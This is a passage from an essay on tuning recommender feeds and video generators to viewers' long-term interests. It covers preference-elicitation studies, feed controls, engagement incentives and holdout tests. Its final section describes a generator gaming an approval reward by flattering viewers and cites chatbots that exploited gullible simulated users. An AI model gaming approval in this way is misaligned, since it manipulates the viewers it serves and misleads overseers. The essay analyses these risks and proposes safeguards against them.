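The person first comments on a few examples of an AI agent's behaviour. A language model guesses which features the person is paying attention to, suggests others and asks whether they matter. It then asks about the example it is least sure how to judge. The whole conversation goes into the prompt of a language model that judges new examples on the person's behalf. With Ruth, the system might observe that she dislikes pranks in which the target looks frightened, and ask whether it matters if the target laughs at the end.

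In the first study, 21 people judged whether a simulated agent picking apples among its neighbours' orchards was behaving respectfully. The conversations took about 16 minutes. The resulting reward models matched people's own judgements with 68% accuracy, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective questions and 50% for guessing. In the second study, nine people judged dilemmas involving self-driving cars, and accuracy was 65% with the reflective questions and 53% without them.

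Simpler methods can do better when there is plenty of data. A small neural network trained on 30 of a person's own judgements reached only 59% in the apple study, but 79% in the study of self-driving cars. So reflective conversation seems most useful when people disagree about what a word like "respectful" means and each person can give only a few examples.

The system's suggestions also changed some participants' definitions of respect. The researchers see this as a benefit of reflection, and it may well be. But participants had the conversation before making the judgements used for scoring, so part of the improvement may have come from the system moving them towards ideas it had just recorded. A company that wrote the questions to suit its own feed could change Ruth's standards while she believed she was explaining them. Having an independent body write the questions, and recording her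 wishes before the conversation, would reduce this risk. The studies tested neither precaution. They measured only how well the reward models predicted judgements, and did not train a generator on those models.

### Instructions in the viewer's own words

Ruth could also tell the system what she wants. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) announced a tool for this on Threads, Meta's text-based social network. A user writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something, and the feed adjusts for three days. Other users can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds. According to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution*, Threads added a private version in June 2026 that lasts one, three or seven days. Instagram now shows users the interests it has inferred for them and lets them change the list, and TikTok has sliders for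 topics such as sport and dance.

Instagram's list might help people notice drift. If Ruth opened it in March and found pranks at the top, she could ask herself whether she was happy about that. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, designed a mock-up of TikTok with a "data diary", which shows how a user's actions have changed their recommendations over recent months. Another setting lets users choose whether recent or long-term behaviour counts for more. The 19 people who tried the mock-up wanted this sort of control, but it wasn't a working feed, so the study can't show whether they would use the controls every week or benefit from them.

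The Threads tools suit passing interests, such as a live basketball game or a TV show whose ending the user doesn't want to know yet. A user who wants to be a different sort of viewer by next spring needs a request that lasts longer than seven days. Users who want a lasting change after a Dear Algo request can follow more people and topics, as Social Media Today points out, but then they are steering the feed through their behaviour again. Instagram's tool doesn't let users ask for more posts from the accounts they follow, according to Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*.

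There is little evidence that many people use such controls. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a commentary based partly on conversations with platform designers, describes existing controls as limited and underused, though it reports signs that some users want more of them. Meta's announcement gives no figures on how many people use Dear Algo or whether they are happier with their feeds afterwards.

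Other people can exploit the controls too. *Forget 'Subscribe'* (Houghton, 2026) encourages musicians to boost their reach by getting fans to use these controls. This is easier when followers can copy a request with one tap. The private version makes copying harder, but a musician can still tell fans what to type.

An adaptive generator could follow more detailed instructions than a recommender, because it can make what a viewer describes rather than choose from existing clips. She might ask for gardening clips with a slow narrator and a proper ending. But if training still rewarded watch time, the generator would learn to make whichever clips fit her description and kept her watching longest. Written instructions therefore work better as part of the reward than as a filter on a system trained for engagement.

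### Who bears the cost

Companies that sell advertising have a financial reason to resist such objectives. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told an Australian press briefing in September 2026 that engagement can fall by up to 50% when users switch to a chronological feed, and that satisfaction also drops sharply. Australia was then consulting on a law that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off. Constantin (2026), in *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, replies that the proposed law is meant to reduce time on the platform.

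Mosseri's point about satisfaction is harder to dismiss, but *Better Feeds*, an expert report the Knight-Georgetown Institute published in March 2025, calls the choice between chronological feeds and today's defaults a false one. Feeds can stay personalised and still aim at what the institute calls long-term user value, which its *Better Feeds EU Policy Brief 2025* describes as outcomes that match people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences".

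Engagement is also some evidence of value. In Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Jonathan Stray, who works on alternative ranking methods, argues that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. This is plausible for many users, but the friendly chatbots in the month-long trial show that people can want something more while enjoying it less. According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, while the heaviest social media users prefer algorithmic ones by 44% to 38%. The poll can't show whether these users spend more time on social media because the algorithm suits them or came to like the algorithm through heavy use.

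The experiment with ideal preferences suggests that a company could recover its losses by charging users more. If people would pay 19% more for a service they click on less, a subscription business might gain, but a business that charges advertisers per view would not. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that the most promising new designs are at companies that don't depend on conventional advertising, and that many companies tie employees' performance reviews to engagement. A product team that made Ruth happier in fewer minutes could therefore be penalised.

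The institute's expert report would require platforms to disclose how they measure long-term user value and which metrics they use to judge the teams that design their feeds. Disclosure would make it harder for platforms to claim that they serve viewers while paying staff to increase watch time. But platforms would still have a commercial incentive to increase it, and no trial has shown how companies would respond to the institute's proposals.

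### Year-long holdout groups

The expert report also proposes a way to test whether a new design is good for people. Platforms would continuously maintain holdouts, which are groups of users who don't get design changes for at least 12 months. The platforms would publish the combined results and let an independent auditor check them.

The length of a holdout matters because a good change can look like a failure at first. If Threads sent fewer annoying notifications, people might open it less often this month but be more satisfied, and more likely to still use it, by next year. According to the institute's later commentary, most platforms don't run holdouts for longer than a quarter.

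To reliably detect a shift of 0.03 standard deviations in the answers to a survey question, a platform would need about 8,700 answers from a holdout group, if it could compare them with answers from a much larger number of other users. That is easy for Instagram but hard for a small company, which would have to keep a large share of its users on an old version. Experiments can also interfere with each other if users are in too many holdouts at once.

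As proposed, the holdout group doesn't get new changes but continues to use the older feed. Like the trials on Facebook, the comparison therefore couldn't detect drift that both versions cause. To measure an adaptive generator's effect, a company would have to run something like the eight-week trial described earlier on new users, starting on their first day.

Holdouts can also harm the people in them. Shopifreaks' *TikTok kept 10% of US users out* (2026) relays a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation into a change that TikTok made in 2021 to break up filter bubbles. TikTok withheld the change from about 15 million Americans to measure how much it reduced daily active users. In March 2023, an internal review of a 16-year-old's account found that the protections didn't apply to him because of the holdout, and recommended shrinking the group to less than 1% of users.

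Companies can already run comparisons that last more than a year, at least when they want to know the cost to their own business. A safer rule would let them withhold new kinds of personalisation from some people, but not protections, and would exclude minors. Independent auditors could also insist that the company measure what viewers think of the change as well as how often they come back.

### When a generator learns to win approval

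Suppose a company rewards its generator whenever Ruth says her time was well spent. The generator can earn this reward by making better clips, but it can also end ten minutes of pranks with a quick tip about slugs, so that the evening feels useful, or have the host tell viewers they have earned a rest. The chatbots that learned to exploit gullible simulated users show that training on approval can go wrong this way. If the reward comes from a model that predicts survey answers, the generator might also find clips that the model rates more highly than real viewers would.

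Asking later should help, because a flattering remark at the end of a clip probably has less effect on what Ruth thinks of her month. The friendly chatbots lost most of their advantage in ratings over four weeks. But even fewer viewers answer later questions, and by then Ruth's standards may have changed. The live tests of survey-based ranking lasted about a week where their length is known, and all of them used existing videos, so they can't show whether delayed questions would protect people from a generator.

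A company could also keep some questions out of training. If Ruth and other viewers increasingly say that their time was well spent, but no more of them choose to keep the feed when offered an easy way to switch it off, the generator may be learning to elicit that answer without improving their experience. An independent auditor would have to choose the questions and change them regularly, because a company that saw the results every week could start selecting versions of the generator that did well on them. Holding out questions is a standard precaution against training to a test, but it has not been tested on viewer-tuned generators.

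Wishes recorded before the first clip are harder to game because the generator can't alter them. They would hold Ruth to her old tastes if they were the whole reward, but the system could instead use them as a check and ask her about it when her viewing moves in a direction she once said she didn't want. It would show her what she wrote, tell her what has changed and let her decide whether to continue, defaulting to gardening clips if she doesn't answer.
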